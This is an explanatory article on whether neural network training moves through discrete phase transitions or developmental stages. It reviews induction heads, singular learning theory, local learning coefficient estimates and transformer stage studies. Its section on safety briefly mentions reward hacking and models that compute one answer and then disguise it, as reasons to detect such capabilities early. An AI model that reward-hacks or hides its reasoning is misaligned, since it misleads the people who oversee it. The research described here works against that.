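# Does neural network training proceed through discrete phase transitions and developmental stages?

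## The hypothesis and where it came from

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them. A program feeds the network samples of data, computes the loss (a number measuring how wrong the network's predictions are), and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss on those samples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, repeats this step thousands or millions of times. During training, researchers can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to examine later.

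Researchers have recorded cases where an ability, or some piece of internal machinery, appeared over a short stretch of training after a long period of little apparent change. These cases are surprising because each training step is small and the overall loss often falls along a smooth-looking curve. The dispute is over whether they are oddities or the way networks acquire most of what matters inside them.

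"Structure" in this debate means an identifiable internal mechanism. The best-known examples come from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words), and its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A circuit is a group of components that together do one job. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. One head copies information about each token into the token after it. The other, the induction head, uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". The rule works even on random tokens, so it is more than a table of memorised phrases.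 It is one way for a network to do in-context learning, which means using information earlier in the input to improve predictions without changing the weights.

### A proposal to study development

In July 2023, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden published *Towards Developmental Interpretability* on the forum LessWrong, after a summit that brought together people working on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and specialists in a branch of statistical theory. They proposed studying how mechanisms form in a network during training, roughly as a developmental biologist studies an animal by following the embryo. They wanted to understand the network one transition at a time, whereas researchers in the existing field of mechanistic interpretability usually try to reverse-engineer a finished network.

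They credited the idea of watching training to Naomi Saphra, who had argued in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that researchers who look only at the final checkpoint are prone to just-so stories. Europeans, for instance, once admired birds for their hospitality to cuckoo chicks, because nobody had considered how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved. A pattern inside a finished network might be vestigial, like the human tailbone. Saphra gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Image classifiers often develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Preventing those neurons from forming during training improves performance, which suggests the network doesn't need them. Saphra recommended that researchers simply repeat any analysis of the final model on several earlier checkpoints.

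Hoogland and colleagues also quoted a 2022 call by Teehan and colleagues for more research on how functional units emerge in language models, and acknowledged a debt to the mathematician René Thom, whose *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* they called inspiring "if controversial". What they added to Saphra's advice was a bet on phase transitions. It contains three claims:

1. Sharp changes occur during training.
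2. Enough of the important structure forms in these changes that researchers can organise interpretability around them.
3. Most of what the deep learning literature calls phase transitions in training are phase transitions in the sense of singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many different weights give the same behaviour.

These claims need different evidence. Even many well-documented sharp changes would not show how much structure formed outside them, or that SLT correctly explains them.

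### The sharp changes they had in mind

The post lists five motivating works. One of the two main examples comes from Olsson and colleagues, who found that induction heads form early in training, as in-context learning suddenly improves. Another of the five, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by Michaud and colleagues (2023), treats learning as acquiring discrete chunks of skill. The other three concerned chess, images and very small neural networks.

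McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed DeepMind's game-playing system through a million training steps. At successive checkpoints they tested how accurately a simple linear formula could recover human chess concepts, such as a threat of checkmate, from the network's internal activity. For many concepts, accuracy began to rise at around step 32,000. Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the network also went from giving opening moves nearly equal weight to favouring the standard ones, and its opening choices were then refined over hundreds of thousands of steps. The initial change was quick relative to the whole run, but too gradual to call a jump. Accuracy for one overall measure, the score that the conventional chess engine Stockfish gives a position, started to improve substantially after step 16,000 and levelled off at 128,000.

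The image networks gave cleaner steps. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, trained networks without labels, by rewarding them for giving similar embeddings (lists of numbers representing an image) to two crops of the same picture. The embeddings gained one dimension at a time, and the loss dropped with each gain. For a simplified linear version Simon and colleagues could solve the equations. Each direction in the data has a strength γ. The network's weight along that direction starts at some tiny value s, grows in proportion to e^(4γt), where t is training time, and settles at 1/√γ. It therefore stays negligible until about

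τ = −log(s²γ) / (8γ)

and then rises fast. If s is one ten-millionth and γ is 1, the wait is about 4 units of time and most of the rise takes about half a unit. At γ = ½ the wait is about 8. Strong directions arrive first and weaker ones follow, with flat stretches in between. Nothing in these equations is discontinuous; the steps come from exponential growth out of a very small start. With standard starting weights the picture blurs, and in two of the three training methods the dimensions may arrive "a few at a time".

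In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small networks that store more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions, by letting the features overlap. Each feature ends up with some fraction of a dimension. In one training run, these fractions stayed steady for a while and then jumped to new values. The loss fell suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspected that "seemingly smooth decreases of the loss curve in larger models" are really many small jumps added together.

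That was a guess from what they described as a brief detour, but if it is right, a smooth loss curve is no evidence against the hypothesis. This makes the hypothesis harder to disprove, so a fair test has to look inside the network.

### How much is enough?

Hoogland and colleagues' working hypothesis was that enough of a trained network's knowledge and computation emerges in phase transitions "to make phase transitions a valid organizing principle". They explicitly denied that all of it emerges this way. They named testing the hypothesis as one of their immediate priorities, but did not quantify "enough".

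The wording makes this partly a claim about usefulness. An embryologist can organise a textbook around a few key events without believing that nothing happens between them. Hoogland and colleagues expected transitions to be useful in this way because measurable quantities change sharply there, which makes them easy to find, and because different networks might pass through the same ones. Biology depends on a similar regularity, since every mouse is unique but mice have the same organs. Their most ambitious hope was to read the history of transitions as something like a proof, with each transition a step in constructing the network's final "program". Because the hypothesis is so flexible, it is hard to say in advance which result would refute it.

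By February 2024 Timaeus, the organisation that took up the agenda, had come to prefer the term "developmental stages", since some of the transitions it had found were not fast when measured in training steps. Hoogland, Murfet and van Wingerden are now on the founding team of Resolution, a larger alignment organisation launched in 2026 with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute.

### The conjecture about singular learning theory

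A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, rather than keeping a single set, and updates those probabilities as data arrive. The updated distribution is called the posterior. In classical statistics, the posterior narrows steadily around the right answer. In the models Watanabe's theory covers, which include neural networks, the posterior can instead shift suddenly from one region of weights to another. Each region has its own trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and the best trade-off changes as the number of samples grows.

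SGD, by contrast, moves one set of weights along one path. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for an individual particle, and that a single training run is more like a particle than a gas. They still conjectured that most of the transitions seen in training are genuine SLT transitions, because both depend on the geometry of the loss landscape, meaning how the loss varies with the weights. At that point they had checked the relationship only in the toy model of superposition, by hand.

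Step-like learning alone cannot settle this, because Simon and colleagues derived their steps from the equations of gradient descent without using a posterior. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, later reviewed the post by Hoogland and colleagues and called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field, but pointed out the same gap. Kosoy noted that exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so the theory needs some extension to a procedure that computers can run. Kosoy was also unsure that phase transitions should be central, and thought it mattered more that SLT might explain why networks perform well on data they have not seen, "phase transitions or no".

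### Four ways to fail

Under the heading "Reasons it won't work", Hoogland and colleagues described four ways in which the facts could turn out badly for them.

- Transitions could be too infrequent. Induction heads, in their own example, might form abruptly while almost everything else accumulates gradually, with no marker of the change.
- They could be too frequent, going on almost constantly in some part of the weights with no way to pick out the important ones. If Elhage and colleagues guessed right about smooth loss curves, a model that stores millions of features might go through millions of small jumps.
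- They could be too large. In AlphaZero, the use of king safety, threats and mobility in judging positions emerged at about the time that opening play was changing. If a change like that is one indivisible event involving most of the network, explaining it is no easier than explaining the whole network.
- They could be too isolated. Researchers might work out how a model came to copy repeated phrases, and separately how it came to match brackets, and still have no idea how the two combine when it writes a program.

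In response to the worry about size, the post cites Li and colleagues (2021), who found that models can perform very well even when training is allowed to move the weights in only a few directions. This is less reassuring than it looks, because a single direction can involve a slight change to every weight in the network. A change in only a few directions is therefore not necessarily confined to one place.

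Finding more transitions with better instruments would ease the worry that they are too rare, but strengthen the worry that they are too common. The four planned to spend six months collecting examples, analysing each over the course of training and comparing the transitions with the structures in the finished network. By then, they expected to know whether the approach "has legs".

### Why it matters for safety

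Some abilities, such as adding multi-digit numbers, appear abruptly as models train or grow, and Olsson and colleagues had already raised the concern that undesired behaviour could do the same. They cited reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in how its developers measure success. If such behaviour can appear abruptly, a developer who finds nothing wrong at one checkpoint may have little assurance about the next.

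Hoogland and colleagues hoped to detect when a structural change happens, trace it to a subset of the weights, and relate it to the rest of the network. Safety evaluators would then know when and where to look. Ideally, developers could intervene before a capability such as deceptiveness formed, or stop the training run. They thought testing outputs alone would not be enough, because a model might compute one answer and then disguise it.

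John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied under the post that this understated the case. He argued that between transitions, behaviour changes slowly enough for observers to see where it is heading and respond. Extrapolation fails at transitions, so those are the moments that safety researchers most need to catch. His argument would still apply if transitions were rare, because it requires only one dangerous capability to arrive abruptly. But it assumes that people notice slow changes, and a capability that grows gradually also arrives without warning if nobody thinks to test for it.

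Whether transitions can be detected early enough to give a warning is a separate question. Asked in the comments about predicting them, Murfet answered that training and test performance lag behind transitions. SLT's learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's complexity, had seemed to reveal a transition earlier, at least in the toy model, but Murfet did not know whether that was early enough to catch structure as it starts to form. Limited access is a practical obstacle too. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, even when they give some access to a model's internals, and that seeing more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. Outsiders therefore have to do most of their testing on small models, or on the few larger ones whose developers publish checkpoints.

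## What counts as a phase transition

The term "phase transition" has at least three meanings in this literature, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

In the loosest sense, a phase transition is an S-shaped curve. Some measure of performance stays flat for a while, rises quickly and levels off. A loss curve has the same shape upside down. An S-curve can be identified from a graph without knowing what caused it.

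A dynamical transition is a change in where the weights are along their path through training. The weights spend time near one critical point of the loss and later near another, without meeting a third in between. A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the loss has no slope in any direction. It may be a minimum or a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Training slows near a critical point because the slope is small, so the loss curve flattens.

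In a Bayesian phase transition, the posterior shifts from one region of weights to another as the number of data samples n grows. This shift does not involve a path that the weights follow during training.

These transitions also differ in what is plotted on the horizontal axis. S-curves and dynamical transitions usually occur over training steps, often with a fixed dataset. Bayesian transitions occur as the number of training examples, n, increases. The posterior at each n already takes full account of the data, so training time plays no part. Studies of grokking (a late rise in test accuracy, long after the network has fitted its training data) often vary the share of all possible examples that the network trains on. Studies of emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and then appear suddenly in larger ones, compare models of different sizes, so each point on the graph is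 a separate network with its own training run. An ability could therefore appear abruptly as model size increases, yet develop gradually during the training of every model large enough to have it.

In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) varied the penalty on large weights. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then raised the penalty in small steps and retrained to convergence each time. The error jumped at five main penalty strengths, where the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. This is good evidence that the best compromise between low error and small weights changes abruptly as the penalty rises. It doesn't show that a network learns the digits in five jumps during ordinary training, when the penalty is fixed.

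### The simplest provable case

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out the whole course of training for a two-layer linear network, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Such a network can't compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns very differently.

Each pattern that links inputs to outputs in the data has a strength s. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) gives the example of a network learning the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. A strong pattern separates the animals from the plants, and weaker ones separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

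Let a be the weight that carries a pattern through the first layer, and b the weight that carries it through the second. The network expresses the pattern with strength ab, which should end up equal to s. With time measured in suitable units, gradient descent gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so when both are tiny, both grow slowly. If they start out equal, their product u = ab obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u), and the solution is an S-curve:

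u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting value of the product. Setting u to s/2 gives the time at which the network has half learned the pattern, which for small a₀ is about

t = ln(s/a₀) / (2s).

If a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned after ln(4,000)/8, or about 1.0 units of time, and a pattern of strength 1 after ln(1,000)/2, or about 3.5. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached less than 1% of its final strength, so the loss falls in two separate steps.

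A pattern takes about 2.2/s units of time to climb from 10% to 90% of full strength, whatever the value of a₀. Making the initial weights smaller lengthens the wait before the climb but doesn't change the smooth curve the climb follows. With a₀ at one billionth, for example, the pattern of strength 1 waits until about 10.4 and then still takes 2.2 units to climb. Saxe and colleagues write that the transition can be "arbitrarily sharp", which is true only relative to the wait before it.

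A single-layer network starts learning every pattern without delay. If a pattern starts from zero, its strength grows as s(1 − e^(−t)), where s is its final strength, and reaches half of s at a time of about 0.7 whether s is 4 or 1. The steps therefore come from having two layers that depend on each other. The steps in Simon and colleagues' image networks have much the same origin.

The network can make temporary errors at intermediate stages. In the example with four living things, its prediction that a salmon can fly rises and then falls. The prediction rises when the network has learned to group the salmon with the canary but not yet to separate fish from birds. Single-layer networks never make this kind of temporary error.

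These S-curves are also dynamical transitions. Setting all the weights to zero gives a saddle point, and so does learning the strong pattern without the weak one. Saxe and colleagues note that the loss of such a network has no minima except those at the lowest possible loss, so training passes from saddle to saddle until it reaches a minimum. The loss landscape stays the same throughout training, and the network takes time to reach a minimum that was there from the start.

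The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and a special choice of initial weights, although simulations from small random weights stayed close to it. A network with a nonlinear step between its layers behaved similarly on the same task, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this was "likely to be problem dependent".

### Measuring complexity by volume

The Bayesian kind of transition depends on a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, so it needs a definition of complexity. SLT supplies one, the learning coefficient, and Lau and colleagues defined a version for individual solutions, the local learning coefficient (LLC), in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). Start at a minimum of the loss, and measure the volume V(ε) of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. Then make ε smaller and see how fast the volume shrinks. Leaving aside a logarithmic factor that some minima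 need, for small ε

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) illustrates this with two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂². The weights with loss below ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is just w₁², w₂ has no effect, and the low-loss weights fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. When ε falls by a factor of 100, the disc loses 99% of its area and the strip loses 90%.

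In simple cases like these, the LLC is half the number of directions in which a small move raises the loss. An ordinary minimum with d weights and no free directions has an LLC of d/2, and each free direction lowers the LLC by 1/2. This count doesn't hold for minima with more complicated shapes, but the definition by volume still covers them. A low LLC means that many nearby settings of the weights have about the same loss, so it takes less information to specify one that works.

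Researchers can only estimate the LLC of a large network, which they do by sampling weights around the chosen point and recording how much the loss rises. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that researchers must also choose how far from the point to sample.

### Why the posterior switches

Divide the possible weights into regions, each containing one good solution. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Watanabe's free energy formula gives its approximate value for large n:

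F ≈ n·L + λ·log n + c

Here L is the loss of the region's best solution, λ is that solution's LLC, and c collects smaller terms. (All logarithms are natural ones.)

The λ·log n term comes from the volume. With n samples, the posterior multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by e^(−n × loss). Settings whose loss exceeds the region's lowest loss by much more than 1/n therefore lose nearly all their probability. The remaining settings fill a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ·log n.

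Suppose that region A has a simple, inaccurate solution and region B a complex, accurate one. Doubling the number of samples doubles B's advantage in accuracy, but raises the cost of its extra complexity only by a fixed amount. A can therefore hold more of the probability when data are scarce, but B must overtake it eventually. The switch comes at the n that solves

n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc = 0

where each Δ is B's value minus A's.

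### Five corners or six

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this on a version of Elhage and colleagues' small network. Each input activates one of six features. The network compresses the input into two numbers and tries to reconstruct all six features from them. Each feature has two weights, which define an arrow in a plane, and a bias, which is added to its output, so the network has 18 parameters.

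Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss. In the 6-gon, the six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon and the network does not represent the sixth feature. The 5-gon has a higher loss than the 6-gon (0.06874 versus 0.04819) but a lower LLC (7 versus 8.5).

Counting the directions that change the loss explains the LLCs. Rotating the whole hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 of the 18 directions count, and the LLC is half of that, 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also move, within limits, without changing the loss. These three additional free directions lower the LLC by 1.5.

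The first two terms of the formula give a switch at n ≈ 445, where n/log n = 1.5/0.02055, or about 73. Chen and colleagues predicted 601 because they also included a constant, which they estimated adds 2.75 to the free energy of the 6-gon relative to the 5-gon. The constant arises because the 6-gon needs larger weights, and their Bayesian learner assigns less probability to large weights before seeing any data. They then sampled from the posterior for ten datasets at each n and classified each sample by the number of corners its arrows formed. The samples changed from mostly 5-gons to mostly 6-gons between n = 600 and n = 700.

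This close match is less secure than it looks. The constant moves the prediction by a third, and Chen and colleagues describe such terms as "not well-understood"; they assumed that the prior made the largest contribution. The normalisation is also inconsistent. Their probability model uses half the squared error, whereas the losses above are the full squared error. With the half, the formula would predict about 1,300, twice the sampled value. The match therefore requires the sampler to have used the full squared error, although Chen and colleagues describe it with the half. This discrepancy affects where the switch occurs, but not whether there is one.

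The "jump" also happens over a fairly wide range of n. Under the same formula, the 5-gon is about 34 times as probable as the 6-gon at n = 400, the two are equally probable at about 600, and the 6-gon is about 39 times as probable as the 5-gon at 800. In physics, a transition is strictly discontinuous only in an infinitely large system. Researchers studying grokking have since looked for the sharpening expected as systems get larger.

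### What happened under SGD

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 samples, starting it close to a 4-gon to make it more likely to pass through critical points with high loss. About a quarter of the 30 runs had at least one dynamical transition. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The plateaus in the loss matched the critical points on their list, and at the transitions the loss fell while the estimated LLC rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Most of the transitions were between variants of the 4-gon, and some runs went from a 4-gon to a 5-gon. The estimator returned impossible negative LLCs for the most degenerate critical points, but it still ranked the points in the right order.

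From this they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: for every dynamical transition in neural network training, there is a Bayesian phase transition between the same two regions at some number of samples. They checked this for their own runs by comparing free energies. Most of the transitions passed, but the check was inconclusive for two transitions between 4-gon variants because the result was too sensitive to small errors in the LLC and the constants.

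No SGD run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although this is the transition that appears most clearly in the posterior samples. With 1,000 training samples, the 6-gon is more than a thousand times as probable as the 5-gon under the formula, but no run trained on that many samples got further than the 5-gon or a close variant of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may be very unlikely at any given step.

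This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which says only that dynamical transitions have Bayesian counterparts, not the reverse. But Chen and colleagues have no transition that shows up clearly as both. The move from a 4-gon to the 5-gon occurs under SGD, and the formula places its Bayesian counterpart at n ≈ 380. However, they found their samples increasingly hard to classify below n = 400, and they advise against reading much into the comparison there.

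The hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. Chen and colleagues count a Bayesian transition whenever one region overtakes another in probability, even if a third region holds nearly all the probability. In some runs, the 5-gon changed into a variant with a positive bias for the unused feature. That variant becomes more probable than the plain 5-gon at n ≈ 1,600, but by then the 6-gon is more than a hundred million times as probable as either. So a transition in training can have a Bayesian antecedent that would have almost no effect on an actual Bayesian learner.

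If the constants are small, a drop in loss has an antecedent if and only if the LLC rises. This makes the hypothesis testable, because a transition in which both the loss and the LLC fell would count against it. The LLC curves of small transformers can be used to test this.

### Does an S-curve deserve the name?

A commenter on Timaeus's 2023 launch announcement asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in the training of networks larger than toy models. S-shaped loss curves clearly occur, but a phase transition in physics requires a change in the minimum of some energy, and the commenter doubted that the formation of induction heads involved one. A simpler explanation would be that a mechanism with several components, each of little use without the others, improves slowly at first and then quickly.

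The linear network of Saxe and colleagues is a clear example. Its two layers are the components, and its S-curves appear while the minimum of the loss does not move. The commenter was therefore right on this point, and an S-curve alone is weak evidence for the SLT account.

Murfet, one of the four who had proposed the research agenda, replied by separating the dynamical and Bayesian notions. The posterior has the same mathematical form as the distribution physicists use for a system at a given temperature, with the loss as the energy and more samples acting like cooling. On that reading, a Bayesian transition is a first-order phase transition, the same class as freezing. The minimum of the free energy changes, even though the 6-gon has a lower loss than the 5-gon at every n. A dynamical transition belongs to dynamical systems theory, a different branch of mathematics, and Murfet agreed that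 the link between the two is "not obvious". The argument for a link is that critical points of the loss shape both. Murfet conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks beyond toy models, but thought it reasonable to be confident that they exist.

Murfet also stretched the definition to cover larger systems, which may not have a clear plateau, and gave induction heads as the example. Murfet thought it might still be reasonable to see the training run as dominated by one critical point and then another. That may be true, but observers recognise a dynamical transition by its plateaus, and without plateaus they have to find the critical points by other means.

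The commenter wished that people who write "phase transition" would say whether they mean an S-shaped curve or something more precise. Much of the evidence Hoogland and colleagues cited in their original post is of S-shaped curves.

The 5-gon illustrates the gap between Bayesian inference and SGD that Kosoy pointed out in reviewing that post. Chen and colleagues note that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or separated by a high barrier. The free energy formula gives each region's share of the probability, but it includes neither the distance nor the barrier height, so it can't be used to predict how long training would take to get from one region to the other. Kosoy suggested replacing exact inference with a random sampling procedure that approaches it in the long run. He also suggested looking for a geometric quantity that controls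 how long this procedure takes to settle, much as the learning coefficient controls how much data a Bayesian learner needs.

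## Developmental stages in transformers

Induction heads were one of the two main examples in the 2023 proposal, and later work on transformers builds on them. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It needs the output of a head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer transformer can't form one.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, most of this gap appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the gap then stayed constant. Induction heads formed during the same period, when the loss curve also has a visible bump.

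Induction heads and better in-context learning could appear together because they share a cause. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture in ways that affected whether and when induction heads could form, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. They also disabled individual heads, more than 50,000 times in all. They rate the evidence that induction heads perform most in-context learning as strong and causal for small models built only from attention layers, but they had mainly correlations for large models.

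Even this change is abrupt only compared with the whole run. The window in which it happened is as long as all the training before it.

### Finding stages in the loss landscape

Unlike Olsson and colleagues, who knew which circuit they were looking for, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find such events without knowing in advance what would form. Their paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, was first released as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*.

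They trained two small transformers. The language model had about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, like the small models in which researchers had first found induction heads. It learned to predict text from the Pile, a large public collection. The regression model had about 50,000 parameters and was trained on synthetic sequences of pairs (x, y), where y came from x by a linear rule plus some noise. The rule changed from one sequence to the next, so the network could predict a new y well only by inferring the rule from the earlier pairs. This is also in-context learning, on a task where the best possible answer is known.

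At each checkpoint they estimated the LLC, the measure of complexity that is lower when more small changes to the weights leave the loss alone. A sampling program starts from the checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step combines a push towards lower loss, a random kick and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss at the sampled points − loss at the checkpoint)

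where nβ is a fixed number that also sets how strongly the loss guides the sampling. If the loss rises steeply in most directions, the sampled points have a high average loss and the estimate is high. For the language model they ran 20 such chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint, which took around 200 hours on a single graphics processor.

They then smoothed the curve of LLC against training time and placed a stage boundary at each plateau, where the LLC briefly stopped rising or falling. This gave five stages each for the language model (LM) and the regression model (LR).

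| Stage | Training steps | Main changes found |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Starts to form the first half of the induction circuit |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads; in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | None |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Predicts about zero whatever the input |
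| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from earlier pairs |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | None |

Hoogland and colleagues identified the changes with separate measurements of behaviour and structure. For LM1, they compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the training data. The match was best around step 900, when it was nearly as good as a predictor could achieve from the current token alone. Until then, deleting the model's information about word position barely affected its loss. The deletion had a larger effect from LM2 onwards, as one would expect if the model had begun to use sequences longer than two tokens.

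The induction circuit took longer to form than the table shows. During LM2, the heads that later formed it had already begun to read one another's output, before their attention patterns or the model's predictions measurably changed. The two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token throughout LM3 and LM4, and the two second-layer induction heads appeared in LM4.

The regression model also began with the best prediction it could make without context, which was zero because the rules average out to zero. During LR2 it learned to use the earlier pairs. During LR3 and LR4 it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs.

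*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar progression in transformers trained on random sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. The networks started with uniform predictions, then used the frequencies of single tokens in the context, and then switched rapidly to the correct solution, which uses pairs of adjacent tokens. Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the simpler solution delays the correct one.

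### Testing the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times, with different starting weights and a different order of data each time. LM1 to LM4 appeared in every run of the language model, and all five stages appeared in every run of the regression model, with little variation. The last stage split further in three of the five language runs, but LLC estimates are noisy late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the extra boundaries. The repeat runs make it unlikely that the main stages are accidents of one run. But all the runs used the same procedure for drawing boundaries, so they can't show that the procedure places them at the right moments.

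One reason for doubt is that the procedure measures the slope of the LLC curve against the logarithm of the step number. Hoogland and colleagues chose this because the LLC, like the loss, changes less as training goes on. On a logarithmic axis, LR4 is less than half as wide as LM2, even though LR4 lasts 194,000 steps, more than a third of the run, and LM2 lasts 5,600.

The choice of axis matters less where the LLC turns from rising to falling, since the slope is zero there on either axis. The boundary between LR3 and LR4 is less certain because the LLC falls on both sides of it, so Hoogland and colleagues had to choose how flat the curve must become to count as a boundary. They acknowledge that the boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing and the amount of smoothing. Once researchers fix these settings, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgment.

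The stages also match changes in the network less closely than a table suggests. Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes that coincided with them, and a long enough search will usually find something. This is less of a concern for LM4, because the induction circuit was already well known and they didn't have to invent a measurement to suit that stage. But they found no significant change in LM5 or LR5, which together cover 213,000 steps. They say that their list of changes is not exhaustive and that their measurements may have missed some. Near the end of LR2, the regression model's embeddings collapsed into fewer dimensions and several attention heads settled into fixed patterns, but the LLC curve has no separate stage for these changes.

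A more basic problem is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is not at one. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a companion post to the study, calls estimating it there anyway "a slight sleight of hand". The gradients in these models never approach zero, so training does not move from one critical point to another. Hoogland and colleagues reply that the estimates are stable if the pull back towards the checkpoint is strong enough, and that earlier studies got sensible results in the same way. The companion post suggests that the model may be at a critical point for some subset of the data. Nobody has worked out a theory for this, so it is safer to treat the estimate as an empirical measure of how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights.

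As an empirical measure, the LLC detects boundaries that simpler measures miss. Standard measures of curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries in the regression model. Two are clearly visible in the loss, and only the LLC revealed the other two.

The companion post describes a second method, which doesn't use the LLC. It records the model's outputs on a fixed set of texts at each checkpoint, compresses them to a few dimensions and looks for turning points in the resulting path. Two turning points in the language model had a clear meaning. At one, the model had learned to tell when a word is complete and the next token should begin with a space. The other corresponded to induction. But a random walk produces similar-looking curves, and the post says the method needs many more sanity checks.

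### When the LLC falls

A transition in which the loss and the LLC both fall would count against the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. These curves show that during LR3 and LR4 the loss on typical sequences fell and the estimated LLC fell steeply.

Taken at face value, this contradicts the hypothesis. One could defend the hypothesis by pointing to the smaller terms in the free energy formula, or by doubting that the estimates give the true LLC. One could also say that LR3 and LR4 are not dynamical transitions, since the weights never settled near a critical point, but then the hypothesis would not apply to most of this training run. Hoogland and colleagues note that existing theories of network development don't account for the falls, and they leave the explanation as an open problem.

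They have a partial explanation of the mechanism. When many weights in the final normalisation layer go to zero, many other weights can change without affecting the output, which lowers the LLC. They have no similar explanation for LM3, where the LLC also fell. The companion post calls LM3 "mysterious".

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the LLC of one attention head at a time by holding all other weights fixed. The heads' LLC curves started out similar and gradually diverged, and grouping the curves by shape separated the heads by function. Wang and colleagues suggest that around LM3 heads in different layers begin to jointly process more complex phrases, displacing simpler patterns learned earlier, which might partly explain the fall in the LLC.

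### From transitions to stages

This study led Timaeus to switch in February 2024 to the term "developmental stages", borrowed from biology, because the transitions in the two transformers were "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps". The companion post defines a stage as a distinct period whose patterns of change, organisation and functionality differ in kind from those of other stages, so a stage need not be short.

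In the toy model of superposition, the weights stay near one arrangement for a long time and then move quickly to another. In the transformers, by contrast, the plateaus are brief and the changes between them take up nearly all of training. LM4, the stage in which induction heads form, runs from step 8,500 to step 17,000 out of 50,000. The step number doubles during this stage, much as it does during the window that Olsson and colleagues called abrupt.

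This study therefore gives little support to the claim that sharp changes occur. Timaeus still expected enough important structure to form in stages to make the approach viable. That claim is hard to test here because the stages of these two models cover all of training, so any structure that forms in either network must form during one of them.

Researchers can still test whether the boundaries are useful, meaning whether a change in the LLC indicates when something worth examining has happened. The language model result is encouraging because the method located the formation of the induction circuit without any information about induction heads. Timaeus described the transitions as "consistent with phase transitions in the Bayesian sense in SLT". That description is too generous for LR3 and LR4, where the loss and the LLC fell together.

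### Where the trade-off works better

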